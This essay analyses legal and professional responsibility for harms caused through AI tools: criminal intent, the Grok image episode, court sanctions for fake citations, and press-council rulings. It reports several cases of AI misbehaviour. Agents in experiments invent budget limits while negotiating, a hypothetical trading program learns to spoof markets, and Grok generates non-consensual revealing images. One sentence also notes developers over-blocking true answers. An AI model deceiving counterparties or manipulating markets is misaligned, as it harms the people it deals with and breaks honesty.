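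The instrument model applies the doctrine of innocent agency to a program, which takes the place of the nurse. If the artists had sent the bot to buy ecstasy, they would be guilty of buying it, just as a man who orders his dog to attack a neighbour is guilty of the assault. Few lawyers would object to this. The model covers every user who asks an AI tool for the harmful element and gets it.

The consequences model extends a rule about accomplices. Lagioia and Sartor illustrate the rule with a bank robbery in which nobody is supposed to die but one robber shoots a guard. All the robbers answer for the killing if a reasonable person would have foreseen it. Under the model, artists who sent the bot to buy drugs would likewise answer for a gun it bought on its own. If the artists had planned no crime, they could still be guilty of an offence that requires only recklessness or negligence, because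 they put no limits on what the bot could buy or which sites it could visit.

The rule about accomplices has lost support among lawyers because it allows a person to be convicted of a serious crime they did not intend. In *R v Jogee* (2016) the UK Supreme Court held that foreseeing an accomplice's further crime is only evidence of intending it. The consequences model also covers fewer cases than it seems to when the harm comes from text or images. A user who wants a sharper photograph has not planned a crime that an unplanned one could follow from, and few crimes of publication can be committed through carelessness alone. An unrequested alteration therefore usually falls outside both the instrument model and the consequences model.

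### Whether to punish the program

Under Hallevy's remaining model, courts would convict the program itself. Abbott and Sarch quote his argument that there is no reason to exempt an entity that satisfies every element of an offence, external and internal, whether it is "human, corporate or AI". He relies on a comparison with companies, which courts convict even though companies have no minds of their own.

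The legal scholars Abbott and Sarch consider the idea where they think it is strongest. They imagine a shopping program designed to buy necessities for student rooms. It starts out on Amazon, learns from its users that other sites are cheaper and that people understand "necessities" broadly, and eventually buys ecstasy, which its developers could not reasonably have foreseen. They call a case like this, with a criminal act but no identifiable guilty person, a Hard AI Crime. Nerantzi and Sartor (2025), in *Crimes without criminals*, use the same term for harm that no human planned or could have foreseen.

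Abbott and Sarch think sceptics are too quick to dismiss punishing a program as like hitting a computer when it crashes. Courts already attribute employees' states of mind to companies, and strict liability offences require no guilty mind, so either approach could be adapted to programs. Punishment might also publicly condemn what happened to the victim and deter the people who build and run such programs.

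They nevertheless decide against convicting programs. Doing so would confuse people about what guilt means, and the penalties could harm innocent owners and users. Treating programs as defendants might also lead to pressure to grant them rights. Modestly extending the crimes that already apply to people, and widening civil liability, would bring most of the benefits with fewer drawbacks.

Lagioia and Sartor argue that a program would be responsible only if it understood what it was doing, recognised the rules that applied, and appreciated how a penalty would affect its interests. It would not need moral feelings, since the law convicts psychopaths who know the rules but lack such feelings. The three conditions rule out most of the tools in this field. A photo enhancer, for example, meets none of them and has no interests for a penalty to affect. A regulator can order the developer to withdraw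 or retrain it, with no need for a trial.

### Proof when nobody can explain the machine

If only people can be guilty, prosecutors still have to prove what those people intended. *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) argues that AI will often make this impossible. It uses the example of Michael Coscia, a commodities trader convicted of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders. Coscia's instructions to his programmer showed his intent. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for software that would act "like a decoy" and pump the market. The software cancelled its large orders after a set number of milliseconds, or as soon as anybody started to fill them.

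Suppose a bank trains a program only to make money, and the program arrives at spoofing through trial and error. Investigators would find no instruction to spoof and no programmer who could testify to one, and the engineers may be unable to explain why the program cancels its orders. Bathaee calls a system a weak black box if investigators can probe it and roughly rank the factors behind its decisions, and a strong one if they cannot. He proposes that the legal test depend on whether the system is supervised and how transparent it is. If a person supervises a transparent system, the ordinary tests of intent apply. If the supervised system is opaque, courts should ask whether the person was justified in relying on it. If the system runs without supervision, its creator or user should be liable for carelessness in testing or releasing it. If it is also opaque, they should bear the risk even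 of harm they did not foresee.

Bathaee is right about trading programs, but opacity matters less when the harm starts with a request. Prosecutors don't have to explain how an image model works to prove that a man who told it to undress a colleague wanted to see her undressed. Opacity does matter when a tool makes a change nobody requested, but prosecutors then usually fail to find intent because nobody had any. Bathaee's remedy suits damages better than punishment, because using it in a criminal court would mean convicting people for carelessness or an even lower degree of fault.

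Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose that the law presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, instead of looking for intent in the program itself. They would hold the people who design and run a program liable for unreasonable conduct, even where a human who did the same thing would be liable only if reckless or worse.

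In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about online threats, the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that the defendant had some awareness of how his messages would be understood. Without such a rule, people might keep quiet for fear of misjudging what the law allows. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reason for examining a speaker's state of mind does not apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. They keep the ordinary rules for human users, because users do have intentions. They would treat a user who writes a prompt to get defamatory material about a public figure, true or not, as having actual malice.

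The weak point of Ayres and Balkin's approach is that the penalty always falls on a person or a firm. Developers who fear punishment will block true answers along with false ones, as some already have. English law has also tried presuming intent from foreseeable consequences. In *DPP v Smith* (1960) the House of Lords upheld the murder conviction of a driver who had shaken a policeman off his car, on the basis of what a reasonable man would have foreseen. Parliament reversed the rule in 1967. Ayres and Balkin's approach works well for compensation and safety regulation, but it does not establish the personal guilt that justifies prison.

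In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay try to separate these questions into three layers. Status concerns whether an AI system is a legal person, attribution concerns whose act and intent the law takes its behaviour to be, and governance concerns insurance, regulation and similar arrangements. A court can attribute a chatbot's conduct to the company that runs it without deciding that the chatbot is a legal person. On this view, Hallevy's comparison with companies goes wrong because it moves unnecessarily from attribution to status.

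Gervais and Nay also want the behaviour of AI systems to count as evidence about the people who release them. In one experiment, they gave a coding agent a task and made its equipment fail in various ways. Over fifty trials, it sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal. In another, two agents negotiated a hundred software licences and regularly invented budget limits and costs. Gervais and Nay argue that as such findings accumulate, firms will find it harder to claim surprise when an agent deceives someone. Releasing an agent into finance or health care without safeguards might then be reckless.

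The experiments are limited evidence, since an AI coding tool generated, ran and provisionally evaluated them with little human steering. They also concern agents pursuing an assigned goal, whereas a photo enhancer that smears a slogan has no goal involving the slogan. Recklessness further requires that the particular defendant was aware of the risk, which a firm's own test results could prove but a published experiment cannot. Gervais and Nay want criminal law to remain a backstop. They suggest narrow endangerment offences, which punish people for creating an unjustified risk whether or not harm follows. Vasquez pleaded guilty to an offence of that general kind.

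### Choosing not to know

A defendant who suspects the truth has a reason to avoid confirming it. Charles Jewell drove a car from Mexico into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. He had noticed the compartment but said he did not know what was inside. In 1976 a federal appeals court upheld his conviction under the principle now known as wilful blindness, reasoning that a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact is as guilty as one who knows it.

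In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court borrowed the criminal law's rule on willful blindness and set out two requirements. The defendant must believe that a fact is highly likely to exist, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Both depend on the defendant's state of mind. Awareness of a substantial risk can be enough for recklessness, but it does not meet the first requirement.

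A press officer who thinks the software has probably removed a slogan, and closes the original file to avoid comparing the two versions, is wilfully blind. Bathaee gives the example of a trader whose program keeps placing and cancelling orders, and who suspects spoofing but neither monitors nor limits the program. Gervais and Nay would go further and let courts infer knowledge when a firm in a high-risk field fails to run readily available stress tests. That stretches the rule in *Global-Tech*, because a firm can fail to run a test without deliberately avoiding it. The inference would be fair if somebody had cancelled the test for fear of the results.

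Wilful blindness matters most under laws that punish only knowing publication. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 makes it a crime to send a message that the sender knows to be false, intending it to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm. A man who believes a chatbot's false accusation and passes it on does not commit that offence, though he may owe the victim damages for libel. The American Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI fakes. If the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publication caused harm or that the publisher intended it to.

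### The images made with Grok

Around the end of 2025, users of X discovered they could reply to a woman's photograph and tell Grok to put her in a bikini or transparent clothing. Grok posted the result publicly under the original picture. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

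There is little doubt that most of these users intended the images they received. They typed the request, usually in public, and the tool did what they asked, so Hallevy's instrument model describes these cases exactly. But the user who had the intent did not publish the picture. Grok's account, which xAI runs, did. A prosecutor under a law against sharing such images would have to argue that the user had published it through an innocent agent.

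Britain has closed that gap by changing the prohibited act. Since February 2026 it has been a crime in England and Wales to create or request an intimate image of an adult without consent. A user commits the requesting offence simply by asking, so nobody has to decide whether the software or the company did anything wrong. But criminal laws do not normally apply to earlier conduct, and the worst of the episode took place in the weeks before the law took effect. The Take It Down Act has a different gap. It covers nudity and sexual acts, but generally not a fake picture of a woman in a bikini, however humiliating she finds it.

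The provider's state of mind is much harder to settle. On 14 January Elon Musk, who controls xAI, wrote that he was not aware of any naked images of minors generated by Grok, and that it made images only when users requested them. He was denying knowledge and arguing that the guilty mind was the user's. There was evidence to the contrary. In August 2025 the technology site The Verge had reported that xAI's video generator produced topless clips of Taylor Swift although the site's reporter had not asked for nudity. By early January, victims, journalists and ministers in several countries were complaining publicly.

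Some reports also treated an apology posted by Grok's account as an admission by the company. A user had asked Grok to write it, so it was no better evidence than Gemini's supposed confessions to Robby Starbuck. The actions of people at xAI and X are better evidence. On 9 January X limited image generation in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office objected that this made the creation of unlawful images a premium service, though one could reply that subscribers are easier to trace. The change shows that by then the company knew about the problem and chose to restrict the feature rather than stop it. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Reuters journalists reported in early February that it still did so in most of their tests, even when they told it that the person had not consented.

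Recklessness fits the provider better than oblique intent, because it also depends on whether the risk was justified. A company that can block a category of request cheaply, knows how often users make it, and leaves the feature on has a poor justification. The provider's goal was a popular editing tool, but with millions of requests it was virtually certain that some of the pictures would be unlawful. It is just as certain that some people will use any large photo-sharing service, or the postal service, unlawfully. If that certainty were enough for oblique intent, anyone who ran a service on that scale would intend all the crimes its customers committed.

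Whether a guilty mind must be proved therefore depends on the law being applied. Paris prosecutors searched X's French offices on 3 February 2026 and summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, for voluntary interviews, which is not the same as charging them. The suspected offences included complicity in possessing and distributing sexual images of minors. Under the French penal code an accomplice must have helped knowingly, so the case would depend on what the people running the service knew while the images were appearing. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had opened an investigation on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. It can fine a company up to a tenth of its worldwide revenue for failing to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, without having to prove that anybody there had a guilty mind.

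## Lawyers who filed invented citations

Judges have had the most practice at grading this kind of fault in filings to their own courts. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by an AI tool, usually citations to nonexistent cases. The list had 149 entries in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Vaquill (2026), a legal-data company, reports that the list had 2,184 entries by 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were American.

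Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* counts decisions, and an entry does not necessarily mean that a lawyer was punished. It leaves out mere allegations, includes a few decisions that left the use of AI unconfirmed, and does not attempt to cover every false citation. Vaquill sorted the American entries and found 885 that concerned people representing themselves and 587 that concerned lawyers. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to early October. Only 158 of the 587 record a payment. The median payment is $3,000, counting both penalties and opponents' legal fees. The rise could mean that more lawyers use AI, that opponents check citations more carefully, or that judges write about the problem more often. Nobody knows how many lawyers used AI and filed accurate briefs, or filed false ones that escaped notice, so the list cannot be used to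 calculate an error rate.

### What a signature certifies

A lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal civil case certifies, under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, that he has made a reasonable inquiry and that his legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. English lawyers have a similar duty. Sharp and Johnson (2025), in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*, held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against an authoritative source, such as the National Archives' database of judgments. The duty is the same if somebody else did the research.

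Judges can assess a breach in two ways. Under an objective test, they consider whether a reasonable lawyer would have checked more thoroughly, as in negligence, but nobody has to prove a loss. Under a subjective bad-faith test, they consider whether the lawyer knew the citation was false or avoided finding out.

In the federal courts of New York, the fault required for a Rule 11 penalty depends on who raises the matter. An opponent who seeks the penalty must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw the filing. If the lawyer refuses, the judge can punish him for failing to check it reasonably. A judge who acts on her own gives no such grace period, so she must find bad faith. Other federal courts read the rule differently, and a judge in Alabama has doubted that it ever requires bad faith.

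Some courts now ask filers to promise explicitly that the authorities they cite exist. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that the Florida Supreme Court began requiring this in May 2026. The federal appeals court in New Orleans considered a similar rule for filings that used AI but decided that existing rules were enough.

### *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had practised only in state courts and had poor access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT. He had never used it before and thought it was a kind of search engine. He asked it for cases in which an airline's bankruptcy had extended the deadline for suing, and it generated some. Schwartz could not appear in the federal court hearing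 the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing on 1 March 2023 after reading it for style.

Avianca's lawyers wrote on 15 March that they could not find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz unread, and neither man withdrew the citations. On 11 April the judge ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca asked for more time, falsely claiming to be on holiday when Schwartz was the one away, and on 25 April he filed incomplete "opinions" that ChatGPT had generated. Schwartz admitted where they came from a month later, after the judge had threatened sanctions.

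In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Schwartz testified that he had never imagined the program could make up a case. Judge Castel accepted that sloppy research alone would have been merely unreasonable. But Schwartz had searched for one of the cases, *Varghese*, failed to find it and said nothing, so Castel found conscious avoidance, which is close to wilful blindness in criminal law. He assessed each lawyer separately and refused to attribute one's knowledge to the other.

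LoDuca testified that it "never crossed my mind" that the cases were bogus. The judge treated his lie about his holiday as evidence of bad faith, but also found bad faith in the original filing, because LoDuca had signed it without making any inquiry. That second finding is sound, though it seems harsh on a man who trusted a colleague of 25 years. By signing, a lawyer vouches that he has checked the filing himself, and he knows whether he has. LoDuca could therefore honestly believe the cases were real and still know that he had no basis for vouching for them.

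Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to jointly pay a $5,000 penalty and to write to Mata and to every judge named as an author of the fake opinions. He added that the record "would look quite different" if they had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's brief or his own orders.

### Two English lawyers under one test

*Ayinde* combined two unrelated cases. In one, Sarah Forey, a barrister still in training, drafted a homeless man's claim against a London council and cited five cases that do not exist. When the council's solicitor asked about them, she drafted a reply for the law centre that had hired her, which dismissed them as "cosmetic errors" and declined to explain them. She told the first judge that she had copied one citation from her own list of cases. He rejected that account and ordered her and the law centre to pay £2,000 each. She later denied using AI for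 research, but then said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without recognising them. By then she had deleted the list, on a senior colleague's advice.

Sharp and Johnson had to decide whether Forey might be in contempt of court. Contempt requires a person to know that the material is false or to lack an honest belief that it is true, so negligence is not enough. The judges thought that Forey had either deliberately invented the citations or used AI and signed an untrue denial, and that either would be contempt. These possibilities leave out someone who copied an AI summary without realising what it was, and whose denial would be honest. The judges said they had no evidence that the fake cases had come from such a summary. They found that the threshold for contempt proceedings was met but brought none, partly because Forey was so junior and her supervision was in question.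 They referred her to her regulator.

The other case was a claim for £89.4 million against two Qatari financial companies. The solicitor, Abid Hussain, had relied on legal research that his client had done with AI tools. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were of cases that do not exist. Hussain admitted this, apologised and reported himself to his regulator. The judges called his failure to check the citations lamentable but believed he had not known they were fake. One of the fake decisions was attributed to the judge who was going to read it, so a deliberate deception could not have worked. The judges held that the threshold for contempt was not met, but also referred him to the regulator.

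Hussain's filings contained more false cases than Forey's, and his reliance on a client's research was extraordinary, yet the judges made a milder finding about his state of mind. They could reconcile his account with the evidence, but Forey's account had changed and remained unexplained.

### Prompt confession in Alabama

Candour helped much less in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama. Lawyers at Butler Snow, a large firm defending the state's former prisons chief, filed two motions containing five false citations. The opposing side pointed them out on 15 May 2025. Judge Anna Manasco demanded an explanation the next day, a Friday, and the lawyers confessed the following Monday.

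Matthew Reeves, a partner, took the citations from ChatGPT without checking them, in breach of the firm's policy. William Cranford, who signed the motions, checked Reeves's additions only for grammar and typing errors. William Lunsford, the head of their group, skimmed one motion and did not read the other, though his name was on both. Neither Cranford nor Lunsford knew that Reeves had used AI.

Rule 11 does not cover motions about the exchange of evidence, so Manasco had to use the court's inherent power, which requires bad faith or something equivalent. She called Reeves's conduct "recklessness in the extreme", given how many warnings he had received. Her finding that Cranford's and Lunsford's conduct was also equivalent to bad faith is easier to dispute. Her appeals court holds that simple recklessness is not enough, and Cranford's assumption that a partner had checked his own citations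 looks more like gross carelessness. Manasco reasoned that even a spot check would have exposed the problem and that Cranford had made no effort at all. She also faulted Lunsford for asking, three hours after her order, to be excused from the hearing.

Manasco disqualified all three from the case, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar. They had to send her order to the clients, opponents and judges in all their pending cases. She thought the growing number of such cases proved that fines did not deter lawyers. When the firm argued that real cases supported the same legal points, she called this "a stroke of pure luck". She spared the firm because it had warned its staff about AI since 2023 and had paid outside lawyers to check more than 2,400 citations in its other filings. They found no problems, which also persuaded her not to suspend the three men from practice in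 the district.

It is unclear whether the harsher penalty deterred anyone. Eight months later, the same court decided *State National v. Dimon Treadwell* (2026), in which a lawyer admitted that AI tools had invented the quotations in his filing and blamed his own "lack of diligence".

### Evasion in 2026

Many recent cases involve invented quotations from real decisions, which are harder to spot than invented decisions. Elrod (2026) listed 16 in one brief in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, along with five other misstatements. The lawyer, Heather Hersh, was appealing against a penalty that a lower court had imposed on a colleague for poor preparation. She first told the appeals court in New Orleans that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases", without mentioning AI. The judges searched the free databases she named and found none of the quotations. When asked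 directly about AI, she said she had used it only to organise the brief and shorten paragraphs.

The court found that AI had written much or all of the brief and that Hersh had not checked it. It ordered her to pay $2,500, and Elrod wrote that a more forthcoming lawyer would probably have received a lighter penalty. It is hard to tell how much her evasions affected the penalty, because a judge in Texas had found her reckless in another case in 2025 and warned her not to do it again.

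The federal appeals court in San Francisco went further in *Lnu v. Blanche* in June 2026. It suspended the lawyers from practice before it for six months and fined them $2,500 each, according to Vaquill. Their motion to correct the errors did not disclose that AI had caused them, and the court said disclosure and an apology might have earned a lighter penalty. In an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases were supposed to support. The judge called this a cover-up. The resulting bill of $110,204 is the largest that Charlotin's list records for an American lawyer.

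### The mistake or the cover-up

Failing to check citations is usually enough to bring a penalty or referral, and the lawyer's later conduct affects how severe it is. The judges in *Mata*, *Fletcher* and *Lnu* all wrote that candour would or might have helped. Such remarks are easy to make and encourage other lawyers to confess, so actual penalties are better evidence of whether candour helps. Manasco's survey of earlier cases allows a rough comparison. Fines ran from $1,500 to $5,000 in two cases where lawyers first defended the fakes, and from $500 to $3,000 in five where they promptly accepted responsibility. The ranges overlap, and the sums are trivial for most law firms.

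Courts appear to penalize lawyers more heavily for a second false filing. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 California case, the judge questioned two citations. The lawyers removed those two but refiled the brief with about half a dozen AI errors still in it, and their firms had to pay $31,100. Lawyers who conceal fake citations can be suspended from practice. In 2023 Colorado suspended Zachariah Crabill for a year and a day, of which he served 90 days. He had noticed the fake cases before a hearing, said nothing and then blamed an intern.

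In *Johnson v. Dunn*, by contrast, three lawyers who confessed within days were punished more severely than the two in *Mata* who held out for over two months. The most likely reason is that *Johnson* was decided in 2025, when nearly every American litigator had heard of *Mata*, and Judge Manasco was trying to deter others. Candour probably still lowers the penalty a given judge would impose, but penalties now start higher.

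Judges look at what a lawyer does after the false citations are discovered, partly because it is evidence of what the lawyer knew earlier, as with Forey's changing story. It can also be a new wrong. Schwartz may have been honestly mistaken on 1 March, but by 25 April his opponent and the judge had both put him on notice. Rule 11 expressly covers such conduct, because its duty continues for as long as a lawyer keeps relying on the filing.

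The comparison doesn't control for differences in the court, the number of fake citations or the lawyer's record, and it may miss cases where a judge accepted a quick apology and wrote no decision. The results also don't transfer easily to people who aren't lawyers. A press officer who posts a picture without checking it is at most careless, because she certifies nothing, whereas LoDuca's failure to check meant he made a false statement to a court. Judges can also question lawyers under oath, and Schwartz's complete exchange with ChatGPT was in evidence.

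Where no professional duty applies, a court has to rely on proof that the person knew the citation was false. In *Olsen v Finansiel Stabilitet*, a 2025 English appeal, two people without a lawyer cited a decision that did not exist and said that their "extensive legal network" had supplied it. The judge suspected that they might have known it was fake. He decided, with some reluctance, not to summon them for contempt, because no judge was likely to be sure that they knew and nobody could make them reveal who had given them the case.

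## How journalism assigns responsibility for AI errors

In journalism, whoever publishes something is responsible for it, however it was produced. An editor who prints a false quotation owes readers a correction whether a reporter invented the words, misheard them or copied them from a chatbot. The profession applies this principle without requiring journalists to certify their articles to a court, and without a press regulator that can question them under oath.

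In September 2024 the German Press Council, a voluntary body of publishers and journalists that judges readers' complaints, revised the preamble of its code to cover AI. Deutscher Presserat's *Redaktionen auch für KI-generierte Inhalte ethisch verantwortlich* (2024) reproduces the new wording, which makes anyone who commits to the code responsible for all editorial content, however it came about, including artificially generated content. The council's spokesman, Manfred Protze, said that it makes no difference to a complaint who produced an article or with which tools.

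The principle resembles strict liability in that an innocent explanation does not shift responsibility to someone else, but not every error breaches the code. The Deutscher Presserat issued a record 86 reprimands in 2024, most often for serious failures of care, so in practice it applies something closer to negligence. German media law similarly requires the press and broadcasters to check news for truth, content and origin, as carefully as the circumstances require, before they spread it, according to Universität Greifswald's lecture notes *Medienrecht* (2026).

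Because these duties concern care, the council has little reason to look for intent. Its most severe penalty is a reprimand, which the newspaper is expected to print and which carries no fine or prison sentence.

### What the rules require

Codes and newsroom rules largely agree that editorial staff are responsible. In guidelines adopted in January 2024, the Swiss Press Council held that journalists and editors "always bear ultimate responsibility" for the ethical standard of artificially generated material. *(Generative) KI in der Redaktion* (2025), guidance for Swiss newspapers, likewise makes editors responsible at all times for what they publish in print and online.

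There is less agreement about what to tell readers. The Swiss council recommends marking AI-assisted content and stating where and how the newsroom used the tools. The German council requires labels on AI images so that nobody mistakes them for records of real events, but decided in 2024 that text needs none. Swissinfo (2025), the international service of Swiss public broadcasting, lets its chief editors decide which uses to declare, and exempts translation aids and spelling checks. Slovenian law has required publishers since September 2025 to label any content that AI generated in whole or in part, as Drugovič (2025) explains in *Photo of Flotilla in STA News Report Was Fake*.

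A labelling rule only helps if the publisher knows that AI was involved, and many publishers of AI fabrications did not. Another Swiss guideline, more useful against fabrication, requires journalists to know, evaluate and name the sources behind AI material as they would for any other article. A reporter who follows it cannot quote a politician from a chatbot's answer, because the source of the quotation is the speech itself.

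The *New York Times* has different AI rules for staff and freelancers. Staff may use generative AI if they start from facts that its journalists have vetted and if editors review the result, according to the policy quoted in Cyca's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* (2026). Freelancers may not submit anything that such tools have generated, modified or enhanced.

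### Reprimands without a finding of intent

Deutscher Presserat's *Mit KI generierte Bilder müssen gekennzeichnet werden* (2023) reports one of the German Press Council's first decisions on AI material. The council reprimanded the magazine *Lisa* over a booklet of 99 pasta recipes with AI-generated text and pictures, because the magazine had misled readers by not labelling the pictures as illustrations. The council based its decision on what readers would have believed and made no finding that anyone at the magazine had intended to deceive them.

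The reprimand of Business Insider's German site in March 2026 was more severe. The site had run a first-person account of working from home with a toddler, under the name of a woman who was in fact an AI, and later deleted it. Deutscher Presserat's *Rügen für Sylt-Video, KI-Bericht und Schleichwerbung* (2026) lists breaches of truthfulness, of the duty of care and of the duty to correct. The council found a breach of truthfulness without saying whether anybody in the newsroom had known that the mother did not exist. It therefore did not decide whether an editor had deceived readers or had carelessly bought the piece from a fraudster. Its finding on correction also suggests that deleting a false article does not count as correcting it.

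In Britain, the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) reached a finding with even less information. In May 2025 the *Telegraph* website published an interview with a family who earned £345,000 and could no longer afford five holidays because of rising school fees. A reader, Ian Fraser, complained that the family's photographs were stock images from 2012 and 2014. Press Gazette reports that the newspaper apologised but refused to tell IPSO how the story had come about, citing confidentiality. IPSO found a "serious failure" to take care, and *02104-25 Fraser v Telegraph.co.uk* (2026) records that the newspaper was required to publish the ruling. IPSO did not have to establish whether a person or a program had invented the family. Because it expects publishers to demonstrate what they did to avoid errors, the *Telegraph*'s refusal to explain counted against the newspaper, whereas in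 a criminal trial the same refusal might have left the prosecution without a case.

The German Press Council (Deutscher Presserat) has held publications responsible for material from outside the newsroom in two cases that did not involve AI. The magazine *TV Digital* ran health pages that promoted individual products. Its editors replied that the pages came from another of the publisher's brands, but the council still held the editors responsible. In June 2026, the council reprimanded the local portal Lokalkompass over a report by a user who had concealed his own interest in the story (Deutscher Presserat, *Rügen für Falschberichterstattung und Schleichwerbung*, 2026). The publisher could not avoid responsibility by arguing that it had merely posted a reader's contribution.

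### The summer reading list

American newspapers faced the same issue in 2025 with "Heat Index", a 56-page supplement that King Features sold them. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* distributed it on 15 May with its own name on the cover, and the *Chicago Sun-Times* and a few others ran it too. It recommended books including *Tidewater* by Isabel Allende and *The Last Algorithm* by Andy Weir. Both are real novelists, but neither wrote the book attributed to them. An article about hammocks included journal references that nobody could verify.

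The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025) traces the supplement to Marco Buscaglia, a freelancer who had assembled it with AI in February. He blamed himself and said he should have spent more time checking it. King Features said that it had a strict policy on AI, that he had not disclosed using it, and that it would no longer work with him. The newspaper's editor, Gabriel Escobar, called the supplement a serious breach of the paper's rules, promised better vetting, and said his news staff had played no part in it. The paper removed the supplement from its electronic edition and reported the affair as news, so its readers could learn where the books had come from.

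Escobar's remark about his news staff protected them from blame for something they hadn't done. It also explained why nobody had noticed the fakes. The *Inquirer* had put its name on 56 pages that none of its journalists had edited. Under the German council's reasoning in *TV Digital*, the newspaper would still be responsible. Only the freelancer lost work over the fakes, although the syndicate and each newspaper could also have found them in a few minutes by searching for the titles.

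### Pictures from Tehran

Images from war zones often pass through several agencies before a newspaper buys them, which makes responsibility harder to trace. In early 2026, European picture databases carried an image of an armed man in black, captioned as Iranian security forces opening fire on protesters in Tehran on 8 January. His shoes did not match, and part of his right hand was missing. *Fact check* (Baig and Kietzmann 2026), which covers mistakes by its own publisher, the German international broadcaster Deutsche Welle, identifies the picture as AI-generated. It came from the Iranian agency SalamPix, which supplied the French agency Abaca Press. Abaca distributed SalamPix's pictures to other agencies, including dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago in Germany, which sold them to newsrooms.

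The Dutch agency ANP raised the alarm in early March, when it removed about 1,000 pictures of Iran from its database. *Der Spiegel* then had a forensics firm examine five suspicious images. According to The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI end up in major German media*, the firm judged three of them likely AI-generated, found traces of an image generator in a fourth, and cleared the fifth, a picture of schoolgirls. The article also names *Die Zeit*, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, *Stern* and several broadcasters as affected.

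Each party could blame whoever had supplied it with the images. The newsrooms had bought them from reputable agencies, which had bought them from Abaca. Abaca's head, Jean-Michel Psaila, acknowledged that SalamPix had worked sloppily, and an Iranian photographer admitted giving SalamPix images from a platform run by Iran's Revolutionary Guards without labelling them. The photographer may have known exactly what he was passing on, but whoever made the images for the platform is most likely to have wanted to deceive viewers. Agencies blocked SalamPix and told their customers to withdraw its pictures. Neither account mentions any penalty for a picture editor or an agency employee.

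Readers learned more in this affair than in most. The Dutch broadcaster RTL told readers which three pictures it had removed and why. DW deleted all its SalamPix material and put a correction under each article it had changed.

German law gives newsrooms some excuse for having used the pictures. Under the "agency privilege", they may generally rely on material from recognised news agencies without rechecking it, much as many American courts allow for wire reports. The privilege depends on who supplied the material. When the *Berliner Zeitung* repeated another outlet's false story that Afghans had missed their flight to Germany because they were shopping, the Presserat reprimanded it in March 2026, partly for relying on that outlet alone. Some such privilege is unavoidable. DW receives an average of 140,000 agency pictures a day, and 49 people would need an eight-hour shift to look at each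 one for ten seconds. But it publishes far fewer, and a picture editor who zoomed in on the ones chosen for publication could have noticed the mismatched shoes.

BVPA's *Vertrauen in visuelle Informationen sichern* (2026), a position paper published in June by the German picture agencies' trade association, explains that agencies check a picture's origin, metadata and plausibility, but that nobody can guarantee every picture is authentic. It states that verification and the final decision to publish remain a central task of the picture desks. If newsrooms rely on the agencies under the privilege while the agencies rely on the newsrooms to verify, each can honestly believe that the other does the decisive check.

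### A correspondent recalled

On 13 February 2026 the midday programme of the German public broadcaster ZDF showed an accurate report about children's fear of immigration raids in the United States. Two days later ZDF's main evening news programme, *heute journal*, broadcast a shorter version with two new clips. One, in which immigration officers appeared to separate a mother from her children, was AI-generated and carried the visible watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The other showed the real arrest in 2022 of a Florida teenager who had threatened a school shooting.

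ZDF's explanation changed during the week. heise online's *ZDF* reports that the broadcaster first called the breach of its rules a "technical error", and that a note on the corrected version mentioned only a change for editorial reasons. On the Tuesday after the broadcast, ZDF's news director, Anne Gellinek, apologised on air. That Friday, ZDF recalled its New York correspondent, Nicola Albrecht, with immediate effect. The Local's *German broadcaster recalls correspondent over AI-generated images* (2026) quotes the editor-in-chief, Bettina Schausten, calling the damage "considerable". ZDF also announced retraining for its staff.

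ZDF said that Albrecht took both clips from the internet when she adapted the report. The AI footage had a visible watermark, and ZDF acknowledged that the editors of *heute journal* should have noticed the footage when they approved it. But heise online's *ZDF recalls correspondent after AI fiasco* points out that ZDF did not say who gave that approval, or who wanted the report changed and why. Viewers therefore learned who chose the clip but not who approved it.

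### A quotation nobody spoke

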